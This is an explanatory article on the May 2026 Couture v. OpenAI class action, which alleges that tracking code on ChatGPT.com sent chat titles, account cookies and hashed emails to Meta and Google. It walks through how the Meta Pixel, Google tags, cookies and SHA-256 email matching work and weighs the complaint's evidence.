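# The claim that ChatGPT's website sent user data to Meta and Google: the May 2026 class action against OpenAI

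## The lawsuits and how website tracking code works

*Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* is a proposed class action in a federal court in California about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI runs at ChatGPT.com. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user, alleges that OpenAI built tracking code from Meta and Google into the site and that this code sent both companies the topics of users' conversations, along with identifiers that tie a conversation to a Facebook or Google account. She also alleges that users never consented and that Meta and Google used the data to target advertising. Her law firm, Bursor & Fisher, made these allegations in its 36-page *Class Action Complaint*, dated 13 May 2026.

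Both pieces of code are standard products that site owners embed in their websites. The Meta Pixel, which Couture's lawyers call by its older name, the Facebook Pixel, is JavaScript code that reports visitors' actions to Meta. Google Analytics reports page views and other events to Google. Site owners use them to count visitors, check whether an advertisement led to a purchase, and show more advertisements to people who have already visited. The dispute is about what such code transmits from a website where people type in their medical and money problems.

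### The two suits

Saje Lim, also a California resident, sued over the same two trackers before Couture did. Lim filed a proposed class action against OpenAI Global on Tuesday 5 May 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Accused Of Giving ChatGPT User Info To Meta, Google*, reported the filing that evening, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described it as one of the first federal suits over the disclosure of what people submit to AI chatbots.

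That suit reportedly lasted eight days. According to p4sc4l (2026), in *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, the docket shows a voluntary dismissal without prejudice on 13 May, which would mean that no judge ruled on Lim's claims and that Lim may file them again. This account may be unreliable, because ChatGPT wrote the newsletter post, and Top Class Actions (2026), a consumer news site, described Lim's case on 14 May without mentioning a dismissal. Other facts are consistent with a dismissal, though. Couture sued OpenAI the same day, and the same three lawyers (Philip Fraietta, Max Roberts and Joshua Wilner of Bursor & Fisher) represent both plaintiffs. A decision to restart the case with a new plaintiff in another district would explain this, but p4sc4l also lists settlement and problems with the pleading as possible reasons, without choosing among them.

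Withdrawals of this kind do not settle the underlying question. A plaintiff had dropped a similar suit over the AI search engine Perplexity on 1 May, and PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) pointed out that this suit too could be brought again.

Couture's case, number 3:26-cv-03000, is before Judge Marilyn Huff in the Southern District of California, which includes San Diego, where Couture lives. It began with a complaint, the document in which a plaintiff in a civil case sets out her version of the facts and the laws she believes the defendant broke. Couture's complaint alleges violations of federal and California wiretap laws and the California right to privacy. A complaint contains only allegations. When a plaintiff files one, the defendant has not yet answered and no court has weighed any evidence.

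Couture alleges fairly little about herself. She says she visited ChatGPT.com throughout 2025 and 2026 and entered queries about her health, her finances and other private matters, but she quotes none of them. She says she has had a Facebook account for several years and routinely uses Facebook on her computer, in the same browser in which she used ChatGPT. She also says she is routinely logged in to her Google account in that browser. Much of the case depends on these account details, because a tracker can link a visit to a named person only if the browser holds something that the tracker recognises. Her wording is a little weaker for Facebook than for Google, since she says she "routinely accesses" Facebook but does not explicitly say she was logged in while she used ChatGPT. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) goes further and describes her as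 logged in to both.

The plaintiff pleads everything beyond her own experience "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes to be true but does not know first-hand. Her belief is based on her lawyers' investigation. These claims include nearly the whole technical account of the trackers.

Couture is suing on behalf of other users as well as herself. In a class action, one person brings a claim for a large group with the same grievance. The action is only "proposed" until a judge certifies the class, which means deciding that the members' claims are similar enough to go forward together. Bursor & Fisher put the number of members in the millions. The class would include everyone whose identifying information and ChatGPT communications reached third parties through use of the website, with a subclass for Californians who used it while in California. Membership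 therefore depends on whether a user's data reached third parties, which is in dispute. People whose browsers blocked both trackers, or who only used ChatGPT's phone app, would presumably fall outside the class.

The only defendant is OpenAI Global, LLC, a Delaware company with its main office in San Francisco. Couture alleges that Meta and Google received the data but has not sued them, whereas the plaintiff in the Perplexity case sued both companies along with Perplexity. Couture argues that OpenAI helped the two companies listen in by installing the code.

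OpenAI has responded with motions to dismiss, which ask the judge to end a case early because the complaint, even if its factual allegations are true, does not state a valid legal claim. OpenAI's latest motion, which MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reported on 19 August, targets Couture's amended complaint. Because a judge normally assumes the alleged facts are true at this stage, a ruling for either side would not establish what the trackers actually sent.

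### What a browser does when a page carries tracking code

To open a web page, a browser sends a GET request, a short message to a server requesting whatever is stored at a particular address. The request also includes some technical details about the browser and any cookies it holds for that site. A cookie is a small piece of data stored in the browser that lets a site or a tracker recognise that browser again. The server replies with the page, which usually includes scripts, small programs that the browser runs as soon as it receives them.

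Some of these scripts may come from other companies. To use the Meta Pixel or Google Analytics, a site owner adds a few lines of code to the site's pages, which make every visitor's browser fetch the rest of the program from Meta or Google and run it. The tracker's script then has much the same access to the page as the owner's own code. It can read the page's address and title, register clicks, and in principle read the text on the screen. How much of this it collects depends on how Meta or Google wrote the script and how the site owner configured it. Bursor & Fisher note that Meta's tools collect a page's address and certain background data automatically, and that the owner can add "standard events" from a menu, such as a purchase, and define "custom events". The script can therefore send a report whenever something happens on an open page, not only when a new page loads. This matters for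 a chatbot because a person may stay on one page for an hour.

The script reports information by making the browser send a second request, this time to the tracker's server. Most of the information is in parameters, which are named values attached to the request, often after a question mark at the end of the address. For example, a shoe shop's page might trigger a request ending in `?event=pageview&title=Running+shoes`, where "event" and "title" are parameter names and their values follow the equals signs. The browser may also send any cookies it holds for the tracker's own domain. To the visitor, the page looks and behaves as it would without the tracker.

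Couture's lawyers describe the second request as a copy, saying that the embedded code makes the browser "secretly and contemporaneously duplicate the communication" and pass it to Meta or Google. This description is imprecise, because the second request is a new message and the script selects what goes into it. The difference hardly matters on an ordinary website, where the visitor's GET request contains mostly the page's address, which the tracker reports. It is important for a chatbot because the text a user types normally goes to the server in the body of a different kind of message, a POST request, and a tracker that reports only addresses and titles does not receive that text.

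The lawyers' description is also generic. They write that the transmissions occur "in the same manner on each website where the technology is loaded", and their paragraph on Google's code still refers to "The Pixel", which is Meta's product. The description explains how a tracker could pick up something a ChatGPT user wrote, but finding out what the trackers on ChatGPT.com did pick up requires looking at the recorded traffic.

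Cookies can link a tracking report to a named person, depending on whose cookies they are. A first-party cookie belongs to the site the person is visiting, while a third-party cookie belongs to another domain. When someone logs in to Facebook, for example, Facebook stores cookies in the browser that identify the account. If the person later opens a different site that carries the Meta Pixel, the Pixel has the browser send a request to Facebook's server. The browser may attach the Facebook cookies to that request, and Meta can then match the visit to a profile. This is why it matters that Couture used Facebook, Google and ChatGPT in the same browser.

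The tracker's script can also create a first-party cookie, which is stored under the name of the site being visited and contains a random number. The browser does not automatically send this cookie to Meta, so the script copies the number into a parameter of its request to Meta. The number is enough to recognise the same browser when it returns to the same site, but does not by itself reveal the user's name. Bursor & Fisher allege that the Meta Pixel on ChatGPT.com used both first-party and third-party cookies.

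Safari and Firefox restrict third-party cookies by default, while Chrome has long allowed them, and users can also install blocking software. Two users with identical chats could therefore have sent the trackers different data, with only one user's data linked to a Facebook account. Couture does not say which browser she used.

### Chat titles, conversation URLs and network captures

A tracker of this kind might report two features of a ChatGPT page. One is the chat title, the short label that ChatGPT generates for a conversation, which Couture's lawyers call the "query topic". It appears in the user's list of past chats and becomes the title of the browser tab, which tracking code reads as the page title. ChatGPT bases this title on what a particular user has asked, whereas on most websites the owner writes the page titles in advance and every visitor gets the same ones. PPC Land's *OpenAI's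 ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* (2026) gives the example of a page for men's shoes, whose title reveals only that somebody looked at men's shoes.

The other is the conversation URL, the web address of a single chat. It consists of the site's address and a long string of letters and digits unique to that chat, so a company that received the same URL twice would know that both reports concerned the same conversation. The string does not state the chat's subject, and a stranger with the URL could not normally read the chat unless the user had shared it. PPC Land lists the conversation URL among the data allegedly sent to Google.

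Neither of these is the text of a conversation, but the complaint sometimes blurs the difference. Its headings refer to "query topics", while the paragraphs beneath them allege more broadly that OpenAI discloses to Meta and Google whatever information users enter. The lawyers' one worked example is a question about who won the Super Bowl in 2005. They write that this question becomes the heading of the browser tab. In the traffic they recorded, as PPC Land describes it, the title is "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", which summarizes the question rather than repeating it. The summary contains nearly everything in so short a question, but a user who pastes in three pages of medical history also gets a title of a few words, which leaves out most of what they entered.

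The recorded traffic consists of network captures, which are records of the requests a browser sends, including each recipient and the data sent. Anyone can make one with the developer tools in the major browsers. A capture is strong evidence that a browser sent specific data to a specific server at a given moment, but it does not show what the recipient did with that data. Bursor & Fisher allege that Meta and Google immediately view each report, process it and add it to the datasets they use for targeting advertisements. They base this allegation on the two companies' own descriptions of their products, and the captures cannot confirm it. A browser capture also misses any data that a website's server sends directly to a tracker's server, because that data never passes through the user's machine.

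The browser captures probably come from the lawyers' own investigation. PPC Land reports that they are dated 28 April 2026, a week before Lim sued, with times in Eastern Daylight Time. Couture lives in San Diego, while two of her three lawyers have their offices in New York State. The text around the captures describes what happens when "a user" asks a question and does not mention any chat of hers. If so, the captures are still evidence of how the site behaved that day, but they do not record what ChatGPT.com transmitted when Couture asked about her health.

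## What the complaint says was sent to Meta

Couture's lawyers allege that the Meta Pixel on ChatGPT.com sent Meta the titles of users' chats, together with cookies that identify their Facebook accounts. They support this with a network capture of one request that a browser sent to Meta on 28 April 2026. These allegations come from the original complaint, and Couture's amended complaint may describe the traffic differently.

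### The Super Bowl request

In the lawyers' example, a user asks ChatGPT, "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" ChatGPT titles the chat "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", which the browser displays on the tab. The Pixel reads the title and makes the browser send it to www.facebook.com/tr/, the address where Meta collects Pixel reports. According to PPC Land, the captured request has the title in a field called `pmd[title]` and includes two Facebook cookies, `c_user` and `fr`.

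A Pixel request usually contains more than this. In *PixelConfig*, Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) worked out what the Pixel sends by removing settings from its code one at a time, running the altered code in a browser and comparing the traffic sent to Meta before and after each removal. The table combines what PPC Land reports from the capture with other fields that Ghani and colleagues or Meta describe as standard.

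| Part of the request | What it contains | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Meta's collection point | `www.facebook.com/tr/` | Capture |
| `pmd[title]` | Page title, here the chat title | Super Bowl 2005 Winner | Capture |
| `c_user` cookie | Facebook ID | `100001234567890` | Cookie in the capture, value illustrative |
| `fr` cookie | Encrypted Facebook ID and a browser identifier | `0Ab3xYz...` | Cookie in the capture, value illustrative |
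| `id` | Number of the website's Pixel | `123456789012345` | Illustrative |
| `ev` | Type of event | `PageView` | Illustrative |
| `dl` | Address of the page | `chatgpt.com/c/...` | Illustrative |
| `_fbp` value | Browser identifier for this site | `fb.1.1777000000000.1234567890` | Illustrative |
| IP address | Internet address of the connection | `203.0.113.7` | Illustrative |

For the rows marked only "illustrative", both the value and the field's presence in this request are assumptions based on how the Pixel normally works.

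The `dl` field is the most important of these, because on ChatGPT.com it would normally contain the conversation URL. Ghani and colleagues found that the Pixel includes the page's full address in every request unless a restriction is switched on. Meta therefore probably received the conversation URL as well as the title, though Bursor & Fisher do not specifically allege this.

As PPC Land describes it, the request contains neither the typed question nor ChatGPT's answer. The capture is good evidence that a title reached Meta's server, but it does not support the broader allegation that OpenAI disclosed to Meta whatever users typed.

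Meta's documentation also points to the narrower reading. In its overview for developers, Meta writes that the Pixel can collect the names of form fields, such as "email" or "address", but not what people enter in them, unless the site owner deliberately sends those values or switches on Advanced Matching, which collects contact details from forms to help Meta recognise people. If ChatGPT's message box counts as a form field, a Pixel with ordinary settings should not report the prompt. But this is only Meta's general description, and a site owner can program custom events that send other text.

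Bursor & Fisher also allege that the transmission to Meta is "simultaneous" with the user entering the question. This cannot be exactly right for a new chat, because ChatGPT has to receive a question before it can produce a title from it. The delay may be only a second or two. The reported timestamp does not show how long it was, because it records when the request was sent to Meta but not when the user pressed Enter.

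The example is also harmless, since few people would mind if Meta learned that they had asked about an old football game. The lawyers include no capture of a medical or financial question, although Couture says she asked both kinds. PPC Land raised the same point and noted that it would take discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, to establish whether sensitive chats were transmitted in the same way. The nature of the information has mattered in other Pixel cases. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reported that a federal judge in California threw out a suit over the Pixel and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing.

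The lawyers probably chose a harmless question because they were running a test. Their example doesn't show whether the Pixel would also send the title of a medical chat. It would be odd for it to send sports titles but not medical ones, but ChatGPT might write vaguer titles for sensitive chats, and Meta's filters remove some data before it leaves the browser.

While the Pixel was active, the test would have been easy to repeat with Data Advisor, a browser tool Meta offers site owners that lists the events on a page and the details sent with each one. But the lawyers' capture records only one browser on one evening, and some later tests of ChatGPT.com did not detect the Pixel sending anything. OpenAI had not responded to MediaPost's request for comment when the outlet published *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* (2026).

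### Default settings and filters

OpenAI may never have decided to send chat titles to Meta. In documentation updated on 20 January 2026, Meta (2026) explains that the Pixel automatically sends button clicks and "page metadata" (information describing a page) to improve ad delivery and measurement. Site owners have to add a line of code to turn this off. Ghani and colleagues found the automatic events on up to 98.4% of the websites whose settings they examined, and attribute this largely to the defaults.

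The complaint alleges that OpenAI "chose to include" the Pixel on its site, but not that OpenAI configured it to report titles. If the Pixel sent titles by default, OpenAI would still have installed the code that sent them, but this would look more like a failure to check the settings than a plan to share conversations.

It is unclear whether `pmd[title]` is part of these defaults. The name presumably stands for "page metadata", but Ghani and colleagues say the automatic metadata is sent in fields whose names begin with `cd`, and they do not mention `pmd` among the request's standard fields. The archived settings they studied run only to 2024, and Meta has changed the Pixel since. AdExchanger's *Meta Is Launching An Easy Button For CAPI* reported that Meta was adding an AI feature that automatically collects more page and product information. PPC Land dates the upgrade to 15 April 2026, 13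 days before the capture.

The new feature might explain why the request included the title, though the field could also be older. The timing matters for the class action because Couture says she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026. If Meta began collecting titles only in April 2026, the capture would show very little about her earlier chats.

Meta also has ways to keep sensitive data out of Pixel reports, including a filter based on field names. For example, if the filter covers `lat` and `lng`, the usual abbreviations for latitude and longitude, the Pixel replaces their values in a page's address with the word "removed". Meta itself sometimes adds names to the filter. When Ghani and colleagues configured a test site to send a field called `dob`, for date of birth, Meta blocked it and updated the site's settings to keep it out.

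A filter of this kind is poorly suited to chat titles. It would catch a field called `diagnosis`, for instance, but would miss a title such as "Managing HIV Medication" because the field's name, `title`, sounds harmless. To catch it, Meta would have to check the words in the title or block all titles from the site.

Meta's stricter option, called Core Setup, removes custom fields and shortens the page's address to the domain, so Meta would receive "chatgpt.com" without the code for a particular chat. Site owners can switch it on, but Ghani and colleagues report that Meta is usually the one that does, for websites it places in sensitive categories. They found it on up to 34.3% of the health websites they studied and 8.7% of a comparison group of popular sites. ChatGPT.com does not clearly belong to a category like health, though many people ask it about their health. A title reached Meta on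 28 April, so either Core Setup was off for ChatGPT.com or it does not cover the `pmd[title]` field.

Some of these questions might be answerable from public records. Every Pixel loads a settings file from Meta that anyone can download if they know the Pixel's number, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, has saved many of these files. Bursor & Fisher do not discuss ChatGPT.com's settings in the text of their complaint, but old copies of the site's file could show whether Core Setup was on and when the settings changed. The archive is incomplete, though. Ghani and colleagues found a recent copy for 68.3% of the Pixels they checked on popular websites.

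### The cookies and the Facebook ID

Meta could learn from a title alone that somebody had asked about the Super Bowl, but the allegation that it could identify the person depends on the cookies.

The c_user cookie contains a person's unencrypted Facebook ID, the permanent number Facebook assigns to each account. Bursor & Fisher write that anyone who has the ID can use it to find the person's profile and name. They add that Facebook allows each person only one account, under the name they use in everyday life, so the ID normally leads to a real person. Meta, the alleged recipient, runs the accounts, so it can match an ID to an account whether or not strangers can.

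The fr cookie contains an encrypted Facebook ID and an identifier for the browser. The complaint correctly says that c_user and fr "both" contain the ID, but only the one in fr is encrypted. A stranger who saw the fr cookie could not read the ID, though Meta, which creates the cookie, presumably can.

Both are third-party cookies on ChatGPT.com. The _fbp cookie is first-party, so its browser identifier still reaches Meta when the browser blocks third-party cookies. Ghani and colleagues found that Meta enables the _fbp cookie by default.

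The lawyers cite a 2012 audit of Facebook by Ireland's data protection commissioner for the contents of fr, and a 2019 blog post for the lifetime of c_user. These sources are old, but Ghani and colleagues describe the contents of all three cookies in much the same way in 2026, so the lawyers' description of the contents does not seem to be out of date.

Meta's *Cookies Policy* (2026) lists fr as an advertising cookie that lasts 90 days, the same figure Meta gave in 2022. Bursor & Fisher say the 90 days start again when the person logs back in to Facebook. Meta also gives 90 days for _fbp, and the lawyers say this period restarts whenever the browser returns to the same site. They allege that c_user lasts 90 days if the person ticked "keep me logged in" and otherwise disappears when the browser closes, but this claim rests on the 2019 blog post and may be out of date.

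If a visitor is logged in to Facebook and their browser allows third-party cookies, the request to Meta includes the c_user and fr cookies, and Meta can match it to an account with certainty. If the visitor has recently logged out, the lawyers allege that the browser sends fewer cookies but still includes fr. Someone who last logged in on 1 March could have an fr cookie containing their encrypted Facebook ID until late May.

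A person who has never had a Facebook account has no Facebook ID to send. The lawyers allege that the browser then sends an even smaller set of cookies, which they don't name, and that the _fbp identifier is used in every case. Meta's *Cookies Policy* (2023) confirms that Meta receives information about activity on other companies' websites whether or not the visitor has an account or is logged in. If the visitor has never had an account, Meta might know that several chat titles came from one browser without knowing whose browser it was.

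Couture's account leaves open whether she was logged in to Facebook while she used ChatGPT, but these differences help show which cookies Meta would have received. If her browser allowed third-party cookies, it would probably have sent fr even while she was logged out, because a routine Facebook user would rarely go 90 days without logging in. If her browser blocked third-party cookies, Meta would have received neither c_user nor fr.

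Meta might still have recognised her in that case. Ghani and colleagues explain that Meta also tries to match visits to accounts using IP addresses and device details, which gives only a probable match. Another first-party cookie, _fbc, stores a code that Facebook adds to a link when somebody clicks it. A person who reached ChatGPT.com by clicking a Facebook advertisement could have brought this code with them. Couture's lawyers do not mention _fbc or say how she usually reached the site.

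The capture comes from a browser whose user was easy to identify. It sent c_user, so somebody was presumably logged in to Facebook on it, and it did not block third-party cookies. It is unknown how many of the millions of proposed class members used a browser like that. The evidence that _fbp was sent is also weaker than the evidence for the other two cookies. PPC Land wrote that all three were allegedly sent with the title, but the lawyers name only c_user and fr when they describe the Super Bowl request.

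### From a Pixel report to an advertisement

Bursor & Fisher describe three ways advertisers can choose who sees their advertisements on Facebook. With Core Audiences, advertisers select people by characteristics such as interests and behaviour, which Meta infers from activity on its own services and on other websites. A Custom Audience consists of people who already have a connection to the advertiser, such as customers or visitors to its website. For a Lookalike Audience, Meta finds other people who resemble the members of such a group.

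To create a Custom or Lookalike Audience, an advertiser has to supply data, either by uploading customers' contact details or by installing a tool such as the Pixel. OpenAI could, for example, use the Pixel to build an audience of people who had visited ChatGPT.com and then advertise a paid subscription to them on Instagram. It could also ask Meta to find similar people who had never visited the site. Neither campaign would require chat titles, since a record of the visits would be enough.

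The lawyers also allege that the Pixel allows Meta to include ChatGPT users in groups targeted by other advertisers. Custom Audiences do not explain how this would happen, because the lawyers themselves say that an advertiser has to supply the data for its own audience. A law firm could not use this tool to reach everyone who had asked ChatGPT about divorce unless it somehow had data on them. For the allegation to be true, Meta would have to use the titles itself, for example by inferring from "Filing for Divorce in Texas" that a person might be interested in legal services and adding them to a Core Audience.

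This is possible, but the capture provides no evidence of it. The wording also suggests that the lawyers did not write the passage with ChatGPT in mind. They refer to groups "relating to the conditions about which users took actions", a phrase that would make more sense in a lawsuit about a medical website. In several footnotes, they give 26 December 2023 as the date they last visited Meta's pages, more than two years before Couture sued.

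Meta's current documentation still supports the general description. Meta tells developers that they can use the actions the Pixel records to define Custom Audiences and measure how well their ads work. Meta writes in its cookie policy that cookies help it show ads to people who have visited a business's website and recommend products based on that activity. Couture's lawyers therefore do not need the 2023 pages to establish that Meta openly collects Pixel data for advertising.

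Couture's lawyers need more evidence that Meta added the reports from ChatGPT.com to its advertising datasets, which they infer from Meta's general documentation. The inference is reasonable for visits to the site, because Custom Audiences use that kind of information. It is weaker for the words in a chat title, because Meta could discard a title after receiving it, filter it out as sensitive or store it without using it for advertising. Only Meta's internal records could show which of these happened, and because Couture has not sued Meta, her lawyers would probably have to subpoena them.

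## What the complaint says was sent to Google

Couture's lawyers allege that ChatGPT.com sent Google different data at two points. When a user creates an account or logs in with an email address, the site allegedly sends a hashed email, which is a string that anyone who has the address can compute from it, and a cookie containing the user's Google profile ID. Later, during a chat, it allegedly sends the chat title. Google could use the hash and the cookie to identify the user, and could learn from the title what they asked about. The harm to privacy therefore depends largely on whether Google could connect the title to the user's identity.

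These allegations are in paragraphs 66 to 72 of the original complaint. Paragraphs 46 to 60 describe what Google Analytics can do on any website. The amended complaint, which MLex's *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reported on 5 August, may number these paragraphs differently.

### The login request and the chat request

The lawyers write that the hashed email is in a field called `em`. According to PPC Land's description of the capture, the browser sent a request to `www.google.com/pagead/1p-conversion/16679965591/` at 18:17:19 Eastern time on 28 April 2026, 44 seconds before the Super Bowl request to Meta. The Google request included a cookie named Secure-3PSID and several other Google cookies.

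A field called `dt`, short for "document title", contains the chat title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", the same title that Meta received. PPC Land also lists the conversation URL and a session ID, a number that groups the events of one visit. The lawyers don't mention the title, URL or session ID in the text of the complaint, and write only that OpenAI discloses "that information" to Google when a user enters a query. As with Meta, the reported capture comes from a single browser and supports a narrower claim, that Google received a label for the chat. Independent tests of the site's traffic provide a separate check on the `dt` field.

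PPC Land's two articles differ on which request contained the hashed email. The 14 May article discusses the hash together with the login request, while the 17 May article describes a capture in which the hash appears next to a session ID and the title of the active chat. If the later article is right, Google received a user's hashed email and the subject of their conversation in a single request, but if the earlier one is right, it received them separately and would have needed a cookie or another shared identifier to link them.

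The timestamps fit the earlier article better. The browser sent the login request 44 seconds before the request to Meta, when the Super Bowl chat probably had no title yet. But the browser could have sent the hash more than once. Google tells advertisers in its setup instructions that its code can use a cookie to connect a hashed email with advertising events later in the same visit. This might explain a hash next to a chat title, although the lawyers attribute the chat request to Google Analytics, not to an advertising product.

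### Google Analytics or Google Ads

The lawyers attribute the login request to Google Analytics too, but that is probably the wrong product. Google Analytics measures how people use a website, whether or not an advertisement brought them there. Companies use Google Ads to buy advertisements from Google and to count "conversions", which are actions an advertiser hopes for, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

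PPC Land describes the login request as a Google Ads conversion call, and Google's documentation supports this. Google Ads' enhanced conversions feature uses hashed contact details to work out which advertisements led to conversions. Google tells site owners to check that the feature works by looking for a request to `google.com/pagead/1p-conversion/` with a hashed string in the field `em`. The reported capture has the same address, and the lawyers name the same field. The long number at the end of the address presumably identifies the advertiser's conversion tracking. If so, OpenAI could easily confirm whether the number is its own.

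If a person clicks an advertisement for ChatGPT on their phone while signed in to Google, then later creates a ChatGPT account on a laptop, a cookie on the phone cannot connect the two events. With enhanced conversions, Google's code hashes the email address the person enters on the laptop and sends the hash to Google. Google finds the matching Google account, sees that its owner clicked the advertisement, and counts a conversion.

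Google Analytics and Google Ads overlap, which may explain the lawyers' choice of name. A site owner can install one piece of code, the Google tag, to send data to both. The owner can also link the two accounts and use groups of visitors defined in Analytics as audiences for advertisements in Google Ads. The lawyers describe this link in paragraph 56. Analytics can also receive hashed emails directly, but only if the site owner has turned on two settings, according to Google's *First-party data*. ChatGPT.com may have sent the hash to both products, and the lawyers may have captured only one of the requests.

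Google would have received the hash whether it went to Google Ads or Google Analytics. If anything, a Google Ads request makes the advertising purpose clearer, because a company could use Analytics only to count its visitors. Which product received the hash matters more for connecting the person to the chat. If the hash went to Google Ads and the title went to Google Analytics, whether Google joined them may depend on how OpenAI had linked and configured the two accounts.

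The hash also suggests a more deliberate choice than the chat title does. Meta's Pixel may have collected titles by default, but Google says it collects contact details from a website only after the owner has accepted the terms for this in Google Ads or Google Analytics. If the `em` field contained a hash, somebody acting for OpenAI had probably accepted those terms. They would not have had to point the code at the login form, because one setting makes the tag search the page for email addresses automatically.

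An `em` field alone does not show this, because the field can be empty. According to Google, its value begins with `tv.1~em`, and a long string follows only if the tag finds something to hash. PPC Land refers to a hashed value in the capture, so the field was presumably not empty in the lawyers' test.

### Which identifiers the captures show

Most of paragraphs 46 to 60 could appear in a lawsuit against any company that uses Google Analytics. The lawyers quote Google's help pages at length, including an example about advertising to people who have reached level 9 of a game. They write that clients "like Defendant" *can* use these features, but don't allege until paragraph 60 that OpenAI discloses information to Google Analytics for such purposes. The table separates the identifiers reported in the captures from those the lawyers describe only as features of Google Analytics.

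| Identifier or feature | What it is | Evidence that ChatGPT.com sent or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed email | A form of "user-provided data", Google's term for contact details that users give a site | Reported in a capture, in `em` |
| Secure-3PSID | A cookie that Google sets, said to contain a Google profile ID | Reported in the login capture |
| Session ID | A number that groups the events of one visit | Reported in a capture |
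| User-ID | A code of up to 256 characters that a site assigns to each of its users | Described only |
| Device ID | An identifier for one browser, taken from the `_ga` cookie | Described only |
| Google signals | A setting that links Analytics data to signed-in Google accounts | Described only |
| Modeling | Estimates of what visitors who decline cookies do on a site | Described only, and does not identify anyone |

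The User-ID is easy to confuse with the Google profile ID. In a heading, the lawyers accuse OpenAI of disclosing "User IDs" to Google, but the paragraphs under it do not mention a User-ID as they defined it earlier. The lawyers may mean the profile ID in the Secure-3PSID cookie. The difference matters because OpenAI would create a User-ID itself and would have to choose to send it. If it did, Google Analytics could recognise the same ChatGPT account on a phone and a laptop and group all its chat titles together, but the User-ID alone would not reveal the user's name.

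Analytics normally uses a device ID to tell visitors apart, so the chat request probably included one, although neither the lawyers nor PPC Land report it there. The ID is much less revealing than a Google account because, like Meta's `_fbp` cookie, it identifies a browser but not its owner. On its page about cookies, Google writes that the `_ga` cookie, which stores the ID, lasts two years and that, because it is unique to each Analytics property (usually one website or app), it cannot be used to follow a person across unrelated sites.

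The lawyers' list of identifiers was also slightly out of date. They write that Google Analytics recognises a visitor across visits and devices using four kinds of information: User-ID, user-provided data, device ID and modeling. Google's *Reporting identity* lists all of these except user-provided data. Google removed it on 5 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google Analytics refocuses user-provided data on ads conversions*, and now uses that data, in hashed form, to measure conversions and build advertising audiences.

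This error does not necessarily weaken Couture's case. She used ChatGPT throughout 2025, so the older description was correct for most of that year. If OpenAI was sending hashed emails to Analytics when the lawyers ran their test, the purpose was more clearly advertising than before. PPC Land adds that Google does not offer user-provided data collection to Analytics properties in its health category, though ChatGPT.com might fall outside this restriction, as it might fall outside Meta's.

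Google signals would be the most direct link between Analytics data and a named person. When a site owner turns on this feature, Google associates the data with the accounts of signed-in users. The owner can then advertise to the same people on their other devices. For example, if someone used the free version of ChatGPT on a laptop, OpenAI could use that to show them an advertisement for a paid plan on their phone. PPC Land describes the feature as opt-in.

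The captures do not show that OpenAI opted in. The lawyers write that the login request included "several other Google Signal cookies", but Google signals is a setting, and Google's page about cookies lists no cookies by that name. They probably mean the cookies of a signed-in Google account. A browser that allows third-party cookies attaches those to requests for google.com, whatever the site owner has chosen in Analytics.

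Secure-3PSID is probably one of these account cookies. The lawyers say it contains a Google profile ID but cite no source, and Google's page does not mention the cookie. Google does describe two cookies called SID and HSID, which contain encrypted records of a person's Google Account ID and the time they last signed in. Google says they help ensure that only the owner can get into an account. The similar name suggests that Secure-3PSID does much the same job, and "3P" presumably stands for "third party". If its contents are also encrypted, Google could read the ID in it but an outsider could not.

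For a signed-in user like Couture, this cookie may matter more than the hashed email. If the request with the chat title also went to a google.com address and her browser allowed third-party cookies, Google would have received the title with a cookie for her account and would not have needed the hash to identify her. PPC Land includes the cookie in the login request and in a general list of what Google received, but does not clearly say that the browser sent it with the title.

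### Can Google "decrypt" a hashed email?

In paragraph 68, the lawyers claim that Google can "decrypt" the hashed emails because it receives them and creates the hashes. This is technically wrong, but their conclusion that Google can identify the person is largely right.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the string. It has no key, unlike encryption, which anyone with the right key can reverse. Google uses a standard hash function called SHA-256, whose output is usually written as 64 digits and letters. Google's *Enhanced conversions overview* calls it "an irreversible one-way hashing mechanism".

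Google can still recognise an address because the same input always produces the same hash. Suppose a user logs in to ChatGPT by typing ` Test@Example.com`, with capital letters and a space at the start.

The code first normalises the address, or puts it into a standard form, by removing the space and changing the capitals to lower case. This gives `test@example.com`. For Gmail addresses, it also removes any full stops before the @ sign, so `jane.doe@gmail.com` becomes `janedoe@gmail.com`. Without this step, one stray capital would produce a different hash, and Google would not find a match.

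The code then applies SHA-256 to the normalised address. The result is:

`973dfe463ec85785f5f95af5ba3906eedb2d931c24e69824a89ea65dba4e813b`

The browser sends this hash to Google. Google already knows the email addresses of its account holders and can hash them in the same way. With three invented accounts, its table might look like this:

| Address Google already has | Start of its SHA-256 hash | Google account |
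|---|---|---|
| `myemail@example.com` | `16c18d33...` | Account A |
| `test@example.com` | `973dfe46...` | Account B |
| `user@example.com` | `b4c9a289...` | Account C |

Google looks up the hash it received and finds it in the second row. It now knows that the owner of Account B logged in to ChatGPT. It never reverses the hash, because it already has the address.

Google says openly that it matches the hashed data with signed-in Google accounts. It can identify the person because it has an enormous list of addresses to compare the hash with. The lawyers are therefore also mistaken in attributing this ability to Google's creation of the hash, since SHA-256 is public and a site owner can apply it before sending the data.

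A company without such a list could guess addresses by hashing common names at common email providers and looking for matches. A modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second. Guessing works well for an address like `john.smith1985@gmail.com` but badly for a long random one.

Some ChatGPT users would not be matched to a Google account. Google's published steps do not remove the tags some people add to their email addresses, so `jane+chatgpt@gmail.com` and `jane@gmail.com` produce different hashes. A person whose address does not belong to any Google account might not match either, and a person who uses ChatGPT without logging in gives it no address to hash. Blocking third-party cookies would not necessarily prevent a match, because the hash is part of the request itself. PPC Land explains that enhanced conversions fill gaps in ad measurement when cookies are unavailable.

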